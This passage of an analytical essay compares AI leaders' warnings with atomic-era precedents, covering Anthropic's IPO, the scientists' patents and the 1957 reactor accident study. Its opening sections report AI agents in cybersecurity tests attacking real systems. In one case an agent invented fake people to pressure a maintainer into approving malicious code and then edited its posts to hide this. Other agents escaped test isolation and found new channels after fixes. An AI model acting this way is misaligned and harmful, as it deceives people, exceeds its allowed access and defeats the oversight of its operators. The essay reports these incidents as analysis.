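In July Anthropic judged these cases closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had believed they were in a simulation, but it changed its mind in September. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) concedes that the company had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. It finds that the models interpreted evidence in whichever way justified continuing and pursued tasks recklessly.

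Anthropic tested this by restarting Mythos 5 from points within the original run and changing the evidence it saw. When the researchers made it clearer that the environment was real, the model more often acknowledged that people might suffer, but it still attacked unless the proof was unambiguous. The researchers also showed individual pieces of the evidence to fresh copies of Mythos 5 that had no task to complete. These copies were much more likely to recognise a real system, so the model could apparently interpret the evidence when it had no task.

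The research model's good behaviour was also partly luck, since it kept attacking in most runs when Anthropic restarted it in the same way. The company had meanwhile found a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Opus 4.6. A wider search of about 481 million records found nothing else as serious.

Meta's incident had a similar cause to Anthropic's. Meta told reporters that Irregular had accidentally given one of Meta's models internet access and that the model had exploited a flaw in another company's service, according to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). The model was Muse Spark 1.1, and it changed the other company's internal systems, according to sources quoted in Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*. Two days after Meta's disclosure, US Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to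 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, questioning how Meta decides when to reduce a model's guardrails for a test. Far less is public about this incident than about the other companies' incidents, so it adds little to the evidence on why models behave this way.

### The British test and its replay

AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters to learn what a capable attacker could do with the models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that they occurred in nine of the model's 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

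In the worst incident, an agent running Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several people and used these fake identities to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. AISI had never seen this kind of deception emerge so clearly in the real world without prompting.

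This was partly due to the set-up. In some runs a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude that no solution existed within the rules, but the agent behaved the same way in other runs where it had everything it needed for a legitimate solution.

AISI then repeated the exercise in a simulation so nobody could get hurt. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) found that Mythos 5 often dismissed its targets as simulated people, for reasons that did not hold up. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models showed similar faults, though less strongly. AISI (2026) points out that these faults also matter outside testing, because people increasingly leave models to do long tasks unsupervised.

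A simulation can't fully show how a model would behave outside one, since the model was right that the people in the replay were not real. But it gave poor reasons for believing this, and it had given equally poor reasons in July, when the people were real. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise testers to treat harmful conduct as evidence of misalignment even when a model writes that it is in a simulation.

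### Were these human errors?

The programmer Simon Willison called AISI's result "entirely unsurprising", because the testers had given the agents internet access and disabled the filters. He has a strong case. Every agent was taking part in a hacking exercise. Anthropic did not tell its models which systems were off limits, and believes that none of its incidents would have happened if the tests had been properly isolated. OpenAI later measured how readily a model attacked outside infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that this tendency could drop more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT customers get. On this evidence, someone using the same model to write a report has little reason to expect it to attack outside systems.

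Human error explains Meta's case and the open connection in Anthropic's tests well, but it explains OpenAI's case less well. OpenAI's agents had to break through the barriers around them, and each agent was instructed to use one particular flaw. OpenAI made serious mistakes in monitoring the tests and ignoring early signs, which explain why nobody stopped the agents sooner but not why the agents went to Hugging Face.

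The testers had switched off filters that exist mainly to stop people from misusing a model, but the training that is supposed to make the model behave well was still in place. Anthropic confirms this for its own models, and METR understood that neither OpenAI model was a version built without such training. AISI had not told its agents to leave real people alone, because it had not been clear that models with this training needed that instruction. The conduct nobody asked for, such as inventing people to deceive a volunteer, is therefore a failure of the model even if the testers were careless.

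The sceptics' best remaining point is that all of this happened under unusual conditions, and nobody knows how often anything like it happens in ordinary work. According to The Decoder, METR had already documented dozens of incidents, across all the major AI companies, in which agents acted against their developers' wishes. That is a reason to doubt that the July incidents were flukes, but it doesn't show how often such incidents happen. The loss of control was also temporary. AISI shut down its runs within an hour of its alert, and OpenAI stopped its agents once it had noticed them.

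Amodei argues that more capable AI with the same misalignment could be catastrophic, and he seems right about capability. AISI noted that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on an alert human rather than a technical barrier. A more persuasive agent might have got its code approved, and a more skilful one might have done lasting damage at Hugging Face.

Misalignment is less certain to stay the same. In Anthropic's reconstruction of the Mythos 5 incident, that model would take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, while two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, would do so about 30 per cent of the time. So training can reduce the problem. But the newer models acted harmfully only after writing that the environment was simulated. It was, so nobody can be sure how they would behave in a real one. Anthropic also admits that its pre-release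 checks had not warned it of misalignment this severe. This supports Amodei's worry better than the attacks do, because a company that cannot measure misalignment before release cannot know whether it is shrinking as fast as capability grows.

### People who misuse AI on purpose

OpenAI warned in August that people may deliberately use abilities like its agents' to carry out attacks as those abilities become widely available. It told defenders to prepare for attackers who use AI to work faster, on a larger scale and with better coordination than human attackers. AISI considers ordinary good security practice the most effective response to attacks like those in its test, and the same precautions should also help against deliberate attacks by people.

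Fixing misalignment would not remove this danger, because an agent that did exactly what its user wanted would be a better tool for these attackers. Filters against misuse, however, offer some protection against misalignment, since they block harmful actions whether the user or the model initiated them. Anthropic found that the classifiers on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked its three main incidents. But companies switch such filters off to find out what a new model can do, which is when they know least about it.

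### What this changes about the precedent

A bomb has no aims, so once the wartime calculation had ruled out igniting the atmosphere, the atomic scientists feared what people would do with it. Their remedy was an agreement between governments, which no improvement to the bomb's design could replace.

An agreement of that kind would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI already wanted its agents to stay inside the test. OpenAI has responded mostly with engineering, including stronger isolation, closer monitoring, and training that rewards an agent for stopping when a task turns out to be impossible. It also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and in late August its largest planned training run was still on hold. An AI leader who warns of misalignment is therefore partly describing a defect that his own company does not yet know how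 to fix in its product.

Atomic energy did have unintended dangers, such as a reactor overheating because of a fault or an operator's mistake. Engineers can study such a failure and fix its cause, and the reactor does not look for a way around the fix. When OpenAI's engineers rebuilt their service and cleared the message board, within days the agents had found other ways to communicate and to reach the internet. Safety measures for AI agents have to work against something that responds to them, so the engineering is closer to guarding against an intruder than to preventing a leak.

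The bomb and the power station shared materials, but a government had to decide to build the bomb, whereas the agents that attacked Hugging Face were using abilities their developers had wanted them to have. They persisted for days, worked in large teams and found routes nobody had suggested. Amodei's promised virtual biologist would need to do the same to compress decades of research into a few years. OpenAI cannot remove that persistence without losing much of what makes agents useful, so it is trying to teach them when to stop. It expects other companies' models, including open ones, to have comparable abilities soon, and its own fixes will not restrain those models.

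## Anthropic's share offering and the physicists' government salaries

Anthropic told the public in July 2026 that its models had broken into outside systems. In October it had to tell investors too, because it was about to sell shares to the public for the first time and US law requires a prospectus that describes the risks. Anthropic's prospectus included a catastrophe for all of humanity among them. In a video for the same investors, Amodei spoke of creating "an age of miracles" and of managing the technology's risks while running a viable business, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026).

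*Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes a line from the founders' letter in the prospectus that could almost have been written at Oak Ridge in 1945: "anything so powerful can be used for ill as well as good". But the Oak Ridge scientists had no shares to sell. How much that matters depends on what each group stood to gain, and on how much a gain should count against a warning.

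### How the Manhattan Project paid its scientists

The US government paid for the bomb, mostly through contractors. The University of California employed the staff at Los Alamos, and the University of Chicago ran the laboratory where Franck and Szilard worked. The universities' contracts generally tied a scientist's pay to his earlier salary, so joining changed his income little. He could not own a share of the project, and a patent was the only way he was likely to get rich from it.

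The government closed most of that route early. In 1942 Vannevar Bush, who directed American wartime research, adopted rules that let the government decide who owned any invention made under its contracts. *For Slow Neutrons, Slow Pay* (Turchetti 2006) describes how the rules worked at Los Alamos, where scientists kept workbooks that could serve as evidence in patent cases and anyone leaving had to declare that he had no unrecorded inventions. Eighteen of the laboratory's 500 patent cases rested on Fermi's inventions, and the government acquired those rights for a symbolic dollar. In *The Secret Patents for the Atomic Bomb*, the historian Alex Wellerstein counts reports on more than 5,600 inventions and about 2,100 secret patent applications across the whole project.

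Bush and Groves wanted the patents partly to stop any scientist or company from using ownership to influence atomic policy, as Szilard had tried to do. He had applied for a British patent on the chain reaction in 1934, before anyone had discovered fission, and he later designed the first reactor with Fermi. On 4 December 1942, two days after that reactor first ran, a military administrator asked him to file a patent. Szilard first wanted to know how the government would treat inventions he had made before it began paying for the work. Groves eventually told him to sign over his rights or leave the project, and he signed. Richard Rhodes writes in his history of the bomb that the government paid Szilard about $15,400, which covered his unpaid months at Columbia University and his lawyers' fees.

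Accounts of Szilard's motives differ. WVIA (2008), a public broadcaster, describes a fight over financial compensation, while Wellerstein stresses that Szilard wanted more say in how the project was run. He probably wanted both. Szilard, the most persistent campaigner among the atomic scientists, therefore had a financial interest in atomic energy, but the government had bought it out before he began to warn the public.

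Scientists with older patents did better, but they waited a long time. In 1935 Fermi and his Rome colleagues had applied for an American patent on slowing neutrons, a process most reactors depend on, with a business partner who was to sell licences to industry. The US Atomic Energy Commission paid $300,000 for the patent in 1953, less than the parties had first agreed. In 1955 it paid $100,000 each to Glenn Seaborg and three colleagues for their work on plutonium, after a dispute in which the University of California also claimed the rights. Wellerstein thinks the patents would have been worth far more on an open market.

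Seaborg, one of the seven members of Franck's committee, still had a claim to plutonium patents when the committee warned of an arms race. The claim gave him a reason to want more reactors and more plutonium. But the committee proposed rationing uranium, which would have ruled out nuclear power and made the patents nearly worthless.

The chemical company DuPont had more to gain, since it built and ran the reactors at Hanford, Washington, that made the plutonium. It gave up any patents and took a fee of one dollar above its costs, while other contractors took ordinary fees. Senators had investigated DuPont in the 1930s for profiting from the First World War, and its directors did not want to face that charge again.

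### The 1946 law

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the government a monopoly on producing fissionable material, the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction. The Atomic Energy Commission owned that material and the reactors that made it. The act's patent rules, as the D.C. Circuit described them in *N. V. Philips' Gloeilampenfabrieken v. Atomic Energy Comm'n* (1963), revoked every patent useful only for producing such material and barred new ones. The government could use any other relevant patent without being sued, and a board would decide what to pay the inventors. At a Senate hearing, the chairman asked whether somebody might make the greatest invention in the field and receive nothing. Captain Robert Lavender, who ran the wartime patent program, replied that this could happen if the inventor refused the award he was offered.

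The atomic scientists campaigned for this law mainly because it took atomic energy out of the army's control. It also removed most of their chance of getting rich from atomic energy. They gave up little, since they had already signed away their wartime inventions, but they made no money from the policy they asked for. Private companies could not own power reactors until Congress changed the law in 1954, and the commercial reactor industry had its own reasons to talk about safety.

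The physicists had interests beyond their salaries. The government became the main patron of American physics, and the Atomic Energy Commission paid for particle accelerators that no university could afford. Men little known outside physics in 1940 were now advising presidents. Arguing that generals could not be trusted with atomic energy also implied that the country needed physicists.

But these interests gave them little reason to exaggerate the danger of the bomb. Much of the research money came from the weapons program, so a physicist who wanted a share of it did better by helping the program than by warning about the bomb. Oppenheimer, the most influential of them, lost his security clearance in 1954, partly because he had opposed a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb.

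### What Anthropic's founders own

Anthropic has seven co-founders, including Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president. Each owns about 240 million shares and has pledged to give away 80 per cent of that equity, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. At the public offering price of $83 a share, each founder's holding was worth about $19.9 billion, and the fifth they would keep was worth about $4 billion.

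| Who | What they received or hold | Rough value in 2026 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Szilard, 1943 | $15,400 | $300,000 |
| Fermi and his associates together, 1953 | $300,000 | $3.7 million |
| Seaborg and three colleagues, 1955 | $100,000 each | $1.2 million each |
| Each Anthropic founder | 240 million shares | $19.9 billion |
| Each founder after the pledge | 48 million shares | $4 billion |

Unlike a salary or a one-off award, a founder's stake also changes in value every day. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that the shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November and were trading at about $95 that afternoon. On paper, that fall cost each founder about $4 billion in a few hours. If a statement by Amodei moves the share price by a dollar, his wealth changes by $240 million.

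The pledge leaves the founders much less rich than they might have been. With it, they addressed suspicions about profit before anyone could press them, as DuPont did with its one-dollar fee. But the pledge removes less of the founders' financial interest than it seems to, because a founder who plans to spend billions on good causes has as much reason to want a high share price as one who plans to spend them on luxuries.

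The pledge also leaves the founders in control. A company they own will hold a single special share with 50.1 per cent of the vote on nearly all shareholder decisions. *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026) gives a valuation of $1.5 trillion, which implies about 18 billion shares. On that count, the seven founders own a little over 9 per cent of the company. Lichtenberg notes that a founder could give away 98 per cent of their shares and keep a say in the controlling vote. The arrangement ends once the founders' joint company has had fewer than three of them in it for 90 days.

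The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a check on this control. Its trustees have no financial stake and elect a majority of the board, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, argues that the founders and employees together could overrule the trust, and that the trustees are better suited to general governance than to judging AI safety.

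Groves took Szilard's patents so that no inventor could use ownership to steer atomic policy. Anthropic's special share is designed to give its founders that kind of power. Amodei has a far larger financial interest than Szilard had, but he can also act on his own warning, whereas Szilard could only write petitions.

### Altman, Musk and Hassabis

The other AI leaders have very different stakes. Altman told a Senate committee in 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI, and he received none when the company restructured in October 2025. But he has large investments elsewhere, including in energy companies that hope to supply data centres, so he gains if the industry grows. Running OpenAI also gives him standing and influence.

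Musk has the most direct stake. SpaceX, which absorbed xAI in February 2026, sold shares to the public in June, and Musk controls it through shares with extra votes. In March 2023 he incorporated xAI, and later that month he signed an open letter asking every laboratory to pause training the most powerful models for six months. A pause would have held back the leading companies while his new one got started.

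Hassabis sold DeepMind to Google in 2014 and now works for Google, which has an interest in both his warnings and Amodei's. Google owned roughly 14 per cent of Anthropic in June, according to Fortune (2026), which valued the stake at about $135 billion. Google therefore also profits if Amodei's reputation for caution helps to sell Claude.

### What Anthropic told investors about the danger

Ortutay counts 93 pages of risk factors in Anthropic's 335-page filing, against 38 in SpaceX's. Many describe ordinary business troubles, but others would be strange in any other prospectus. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that people inside the company share this concern. Anthropic wrote that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques,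 including by concealing their objectives, so it may become less able to measure their alignment. It also doubted that the whole insurance industry could cover the worst accidents.

The company also admitted to a conflict between safety and profit. Its success depends on building the best models, and their abilities may advance faster than its safety measures, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). Its financial commitments make slowing down hard. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $17 billion and $895.4 billion in computing commitments. The commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at that rate. Some of the contracts require minimum payments regardless of customer demand.

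Investors can't conclude from the risk factors that Amodei is sincere. Lawyers would advise listing a risk whatever the chief executive believed, because shareholders may sue a company that hid one and disclosure gives some protection. Anthropic had a further reason to list the danger, because one of its managers, Evan Hubinger, had already warned of human extinction under his own name, as the website The State of AI pointed out before the filing. If Anthropic played the danger down, he would be on record contradicting it.

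Mowshowitz thinks the company still played down the risk. He says Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly, treats misalignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem, and understates how much it is willing to pay for safety. He also interprets the core business plan as using AI to build better AI, which the company says it must do to keep up with its rivals.

Anthropic returned to that plan in an amended filing on 10 November. Its safety policy includes a threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI research, because this could leave people too little time to understand each new model. The company said it had met the threshold, judging by the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress rather than by what its current models had done. That statement could alarm some readers and persuade others to buy shares, whereas the signers of the Franck Report had no shares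 to sell.

### How much an interest takes away from a warning

A simple calculation shows what a motive does to testimony. Suppose a listener starts out thinking there is one chance in five that a danger is real, which is odds of 1 to 4. An honest expert with nothing to gain would give a warning with probability 0.9 if the danger is real and 0.1 if it is not, since experts make mistakes. By Bayes' rule, the listener multiplies the starting odds by the ratio of those two probabilities:

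odds after the warning = (1/4) × (0.9/0.1) = 9/4

Odds of 9 to 4 are a probability of 9/13, or 69 per cent.

If the speaker profits from sounding alarming and would give the warning with probability 0.45 even if there were no danger, the ratio falls from 9 to 2, the odds become 2 to 4, and the listener's belief reaches only 33 per cent. The warning is still evidence of danger, though weaker, because the speaker is twice as likely to give it when it is true.

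The effect reverses when a warning could hurt the speaker. An executive who fears losing customers might speak up with probability 0.3 if the danger is real and 0.02 if it is not. A warning from that executive is then 15 times as likely if the danger is real, and it raises the listener's belief from 20 to 79 per cent. The executive's silence would lower belief only to 15 per cent, while silence from the disinterested expert would lower it to about 3 per cent.

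Raising money weakens a company's promises as evidence more than its warnings. A company seeking investment will predict great benefits whether or not they are likely. If it would do so with probability 0.9 in either case, the likelihood ratio is 1 and a listener learns nothing from the prediction. Amodei's "age of miracles" is therefore weaker evidence than his warning, even for someone who believes he is honest. The essays in which he gives his reasons deserve more weight, because biologists and economists can check those reasons.

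All these figures are invented, and nobody has measured how often an AI executive would give a false warning. Much of the dispute about AI leaders' motives amounts to disagreement about that rate.

### The charges of marketing and regulatory capture

One charge against AI executives is that their talk of extinction is marketing, because it makes their product sound immensely powerful. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, asks whether the executives' September warnings were hype to draw in investment. She argues that, whatever they believe, talk of apocalypse lets them avoid addressing harms that AI already does, and that it came just as opposition was growing to data centres and to AI in classrooms.

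Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but accuses him of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules meant to restrain it. He argues that Amodei consistently asks for rules that would give Anthropic an advantage, such as requiring every company to adopt testing that Anthropic already does. Karpf would prefer the government to hold companies liable for the harm their products cause. He also writes that Amodei "is not worried enough to delay going public".

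The atomic scientists also campaigned for a law in their own field, but the law passed in 1946 left nearly all of them with less to sell. Amodei's proposals could be good policy and still help his company, and an outside observer can't easily tell which reason came first.

Some of the warnings, though, predate the executives' financial stakes. Altman gave his 2015 warning early in the year and helped found OpenAI that December. Amodei was a Google employee in 2016 when he co-wrote a well-known paper on how AI systems could go wrong by accident, five years before he started Anthropic. The same isn't true of Hassabis, who had been running DeepMind since 2010, or Musk, who had invested in it. The early warnings are good evidence against the claim that the executives invented the danger to sell something, but weaker evidence against the claim that money now shapes how they describe the danger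 and what they ask governments to do about it. An executive's old and new warnings also aren't independent evidence of the danger, because they come from the same person.

Warnings can also frighten people away. Lennard herself notes that AI companies' shares fell during the September warnings. But Anthropic was worth $965 billion in May and about $1.5 trillion in November, so any harm the warnings did to its price did not stop it rising. The share offering is better evidence against the charge that the warnings are marketing. If fear sold shares, Anthropic should have centred its sales pitch on it. Instead Amodei offered investors miracles, and the company mentioned extinction only in the part of the prospectus that lawyers write. Mowshowitz's complaint that the filing plays down the danger also suggests that Anthropic was not using fear to sell shares.

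Restraint that costs a company money is harder to fake. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for every lawful purpose, because that could include mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and the Department of War labelled the company a security risk. Nolan reports that a district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, that a divided appeals panel upheld the label in September, and that the company warned investors it could lose customers over the dispute. In April, Anthropic also kept Claude Mythos Preview off general sale, though it could have charged the public for it.

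Both decisions suggest that the company's principles are more than advertising, but neither comes close to the restraint that its gravest warning seems to call for. The military dispute concerned misuse rather than loss of control, and withholding Mythos Preview cost Anthropic sales but also brought it a great deal of attention. According to Mowshowitz, the company told investors that it would slow the development of frontier AI only if the whole industry did. That may be sensible, since a company that stops alone might change little, but it means that Anthropic has not made the sacrifice that would do most to convince a sceptic. For Amodei, a doubling of the false-warning probability, from 0.1 to 0.2, seems a fairer guess than the 0.45 in the example, and would put the listener's belief at 53 per cent, between the two cases.

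Listeners do not have to rely on that guess. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face regardless of what Altman owns, and people without shares in the companies, such as the British government's testers, have found similar behaviour. This evidence serves the same purpose for AI as the published physics of fission did in 1945, although it is much less complete.

### People who left

The movement of 1945 consisted mostly of working scientists, so its closest counterparts in AI are researchers rather than chief executives. Amodei trained as a scientist, but his position is closer to that of DuPont's directors.

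Geoffrey Hinton did much of the early work on neural networks and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for it. He left Google in May 2023, at 75, so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on his employer. He was already wealthy, having sold a small company to Google ten years earlier, and he has no product to promote with his warnings. Like the scientists at Oak Ridge, he expects great benefits, especially in medicine. His testimony comes close to the disinterested case in the calculation. He can still be wrong, and his reputation depends partly on the importance of the subject, but so did Szilard's and Einstein's.

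Jacob Coxon is a closer match for the junior scientists in Chicago. He resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, about two months before it listed its shares, and Perrigo (2026), in *The AI Tipping Point*, credits the resignation with drawing public attention to AI safety. Employees who leave a technology company normally keep the shares they have already earned and lose the rest. Resigning just before a listing therefore tends to cost them money, which makes a warning more credible, but they usually still have a financial stake in the company. Hubinger has instead warned of extinction while still working at Anthropic. Franck's committee did something similar, but it wrote to the government in secret, whereas Hubinger spoke in public.

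The Manhattan Project had one famous resignation on grounds of conscience. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, had joined the British team at Los Alamos because he feared Germany would build a bomb first. When he learned late in 1944 that the Germans had abandoned the attempt, he asked to leave. Security officers suspected him of planning to spy for the Soviet Union and had him promise not to tell his colleagues why he was going. He turned to medical physics, helped found the Pugwash conferences on nuclear weapons, and shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with them.

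In 1985, in his first full account of his departure, Rotblat recalled why others had stayed after the German threat had gone. Some were curious to see whether the bomb would work, some thought it would save American lives, and some feared for their careers. So although none of the physicists owned equity, their interests still affected what they did, more by keeping them at work on the bomb than by leading them to exaggerate its danger.

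Unlike Rotblat, Hinton and Coxon could leave and be heard at once. Rotblat's example is harder for the chief executives to follow. He worked on the bomb because of a rival, and he left when the rival dropped out. Anthropic's founders have long given a similar reason for their work, that powerful AI is coming anyway and cautious people should be among those building it. Their rivals have not dropped out, and until they do, the founders can give Rotblat's reason for joining without having to face his reason for leaving.

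## The 1957 reactor accident study and the limit on nuclear companies' liability

AI chief executives sell the thing they warn about, so the American companies that began to offer electricity from nuclear reactors in the 1950s are a closer precedent for them than Szilard or Rotblat. The danger came from the same machine as the benefit, and the companies feared an accident rather than an enemy. They told Congress about the danger themselves because they wanted protection from the cost of an accident.

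### How private companies got into reactors

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 ended the government's monopoly on reactors by letting private companies in, and it made a commercial nuclear industry a national goal. Walker (2000), in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946-1999*, finds that Congress acted less from a need for electricity than from fear that the Soviet Union would develop nuclear power first and a wish to show that the atom had constructive uses. The Atomic Energy Commission offered companies free research and waived the charges for lending them fuel for seven years. By August 1955 five utilities or groups of utilities had announced plans for reactors, though few people in the industry expected quick profits.

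Francis McCune, who ran General Electric's atomic division, raised the main obstacle while Congress was still writing the law. When the government owned every reactor, it had covered its own losses. A private owner would have to pay the victims of an accident, and the damage might exceed everything the company owned. According to *Controlling the Atom* (Mazuzan and Walker, 1984), McCune told Congress that this problem was bigger than any that business had ever faced.

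The Commission gave ten insurance executives access to its secret data. They reported in June 1955 that the possible catastrophe, though remote, was more serious than anything then known in industry. American insurers formed three pools that together could offer about $60 million of cover for each reactor. No other industry had ever been able to buy more than $15 million, but the nuclear companies still thought $60 million too little. In 1955 the president of Consolidated Edison, the New York utility, had said that the insurance problem would not delay his reactor. By March 1956 he was saying that he would build it but not fuel it. Chet Holifield, a California congressman, scorned firms that had demanded entry to the field and were now "putting their big toe in the water".

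### The accident in WASH-740

In July 1956 Senator Clinton Anderson, a former insurance executive, asked the Atomic Energy Commission how much damage a runaway reactor could do. The Commission published its study, *Theoretical Possibilities and Consequences of Major Accidents in Large Nuclear Power Plants*, in March 1957. Brookhaven National Laboratory did most of the work on the study, which is usually known by its document number, WASH-740.

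The researchers imagined a reactor producing 100 to 200 megawatts of electricity, about 30 miles from a large city. They assumed that it had run for 180 days, long enough for radioactive fission products to build up to nearly their maximum. In an accident, the wind might carry these products over people and farmland. The researchers estimated the effects of three accidents in dry and rainy weather, by day and by night, and for two sizes of radioactive particle.

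| What escapes from the reactor building | Deaths | Injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, although the core releases all its fission products | None likely | None likely |
| The gases and iodine, and 1% of the strontium | 2 to 900 | 10 to 13,000 |
| Half of all the fission products | 0 to 3,400 | 0 to 43,000 |

People usually quote the study's figures of 3,400 deaths, 43,000 injuries and $7 billion of property damage (about $80 billion today), which are the top of the range for the worst accident. In more favorable weather, the same release might have killed nobody and cost $500,000. Where the researchers were unsure of a value, they generally chose a pessimistic one. Even so, they warned that an unusually bad combination of conditions could do more damage, and they refused to name an upper limit.

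The researchers also refused to give a firm probability. Reactors had had a good safety record since 1942, but they had not run long enough to provide useful statistics. Nor could the researchers estimate the chance that each part would fail and combine the results, because nobody knew, for example, how years of radiation would affect a reactor's metal. They had to rely on expert opinion. Some experts thought the question impossible to answer, and others feared that a number would make them seem surer than they were. Those who did answer put the chance of a major release at between one in 100,000 and one in a billion per reactor per year. The study warned that such numbers had "no demonstrable basis in fact".

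The researchers made one speculative calculation using the most pessimistic of these figures. A hundred reactors, each with a one in 100,000 chance a year, would have a major release about once in a thousand years. If each release killed 3,000 people, the average would be three deaths a year. Each American would then have roughly a one in 50 million chance of dying that way in any year, compared with about one in 5,000 for a car accident. The comparison is fair for averages, but an insurer could have to pay for all 3,000 deaths at once.

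Judging by their prices, the insurers took little comfort from such odds. They quoted $250,000 a year for the plant that General Electric was building for Commonwealth Edison at Dresden, Illinois. If this bought the full $60 million of cover, it was more than 400 times the $600 a year that an insurer would need to collect if it expected to pay out $60 million once in 100,000 years. Smaller accidents would explain some of the gap, and the insurers promised to return much of the money after ten years if losses stayed low. But they probably charged most of the premium because they did not know how large the risk was.

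### What the Price–Anderson Act gave the companies

McCune told Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy in March 1957 that General Electric would stop work on Dresden unless Congress passed a liability law that session. All the company's civilian reactor contracts allowed it to do so. President Eisenhower signed the Price–Anderson Act, named after Anderson and Representative Melvin Price, on 2 September.

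The act required each reactor owner to carry private insurance and promised up to $500 million of government money above that. This covered the owner and the firms that designed, built and supplied the reactor. The act capped total liability for one accident at the sum of the two, about $560 million. If the damage exceeded that, the victims would share the money, and Congress would consider adding to it. In Brookhaven's worst case, $560 million would have covered 8 per cent of the property damage.

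James Ramey, the Joint Committee's staff director, had suggested the $500 million limit in 1956 because it was halfway between zero and a billion. The figure did not come from a study of accidents. The Commission had wanted no limit, since nobody could say how large the damage might be, and Mazuzan and Walker point out that WASH-740 supported this view. But the Commission wanted a law soon and accepted the limit.

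Holifield argued that the companies could now take undue risks with other people's lives, and that reactors belonged on isolated government sites until engineers knew more. He asked his colleagues why they should trust a machine that "hardheaded insurance companies" would not fully insure. Supporters could answer that insurers cannot cover even a tiny chance of a vast loss, so their refusal did not show that the reactors were badly made. The House passed the bill on a voice vote, after struggling to keep enough members in the room.

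Anderson did get something for the public in return. The final act made the Commission's outside panel of safety experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a permanent legal body and required it to publish its reports on reactors. It also required a public hearing on each application. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) notes that Congress has since extended and amended the law several times. From 1975 it gradually replaced most of the government's share with a fund to which all reactor owners must contribute after a serious accident.

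### The update that the Commission did not publish

In 1964 the Joint Committee asked for a new version of WASH-740, hoping for better results. Brookhaven's results were worse, because reactors had become larger and held more radioactive material. The highest estimate was 45,000 deaths.

The Commission hoped that a low probability of an accident would put these figures in perspective. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) describes two attempts to estimate that probability. A contractor used the small amount of operating data and concluded only that a major accident was no more likely than once in 500 years of reactor operation, which would allow up to two a year among a thousand reactors. A second estimate, based partly on judgement, put the chance between one in 100 million and one in 10 million billion per reactor per year. The Commission's regulatory staff considered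 both estimates useless.

The Commission did not publish the update. Nuclear Monitor (2007), an anti-nuclear newsletter, calls this an eight-year cover-up that ended in 1973 after a request under the Freedom of Information Act. Wellock says the update was unpublished but not secret. That distinction seems slight, since the Commission refused to give the update to campaigners and then to US Senator Mike Gravel of Alaska, though it promised Gravel a new study.

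By the late 1960s engineers had a better method, the fault tree. An analyst starts with a disaster and works backwards through the failures that could cause it. Suppose cooling stops only if two pumps both fail, and each fails once in every 100 times the plant needs it. If the pumps fail independently, the chance of losing both is 1/100 × 1/100, or one in 10,000. But parts can fail together. In West Germany a single manufacturing defect had disabled all the relays that were supposed to shut down a reactor.

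The companies' estimates of risk could be far too optimistic. General Electric put the chance that one of its reactors would fail to shut down in a common kind of emergency at less than one in 400 trillion. Independent experts in three countries put it between one in 100 and one in 10,000. Stephen Hanauer, a technical adviser at the Commission, told his superiors that the company was using fake probabilities.

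Norman Rasmussen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led the full study using this method, and it came out in 1975. Criticism of its calculations and its comparisons with other risks led the government to disown its executive summary in 1979. The accident at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania that March then restored the study's reputation, because the study had identified weaknesses that contributed to the accident. Engineers therefore had no estimate of the odds they could build on until 18 years after WASH-740, and producing it took a great deal of data on pumps and valves. Nobody has comparable failure data for frontier AI, so the Compton constant is more like the guesses of 1957 than like Rasmussen's study.

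### Promoter and regulator

Under the 1954 act, the Commission had to encourage private reactors and protect the public from them, while still making nuclear weapons. Commissioner Willard Libby worried in 1955 that "unnecessary regulation" would prevent the industry from getting started.

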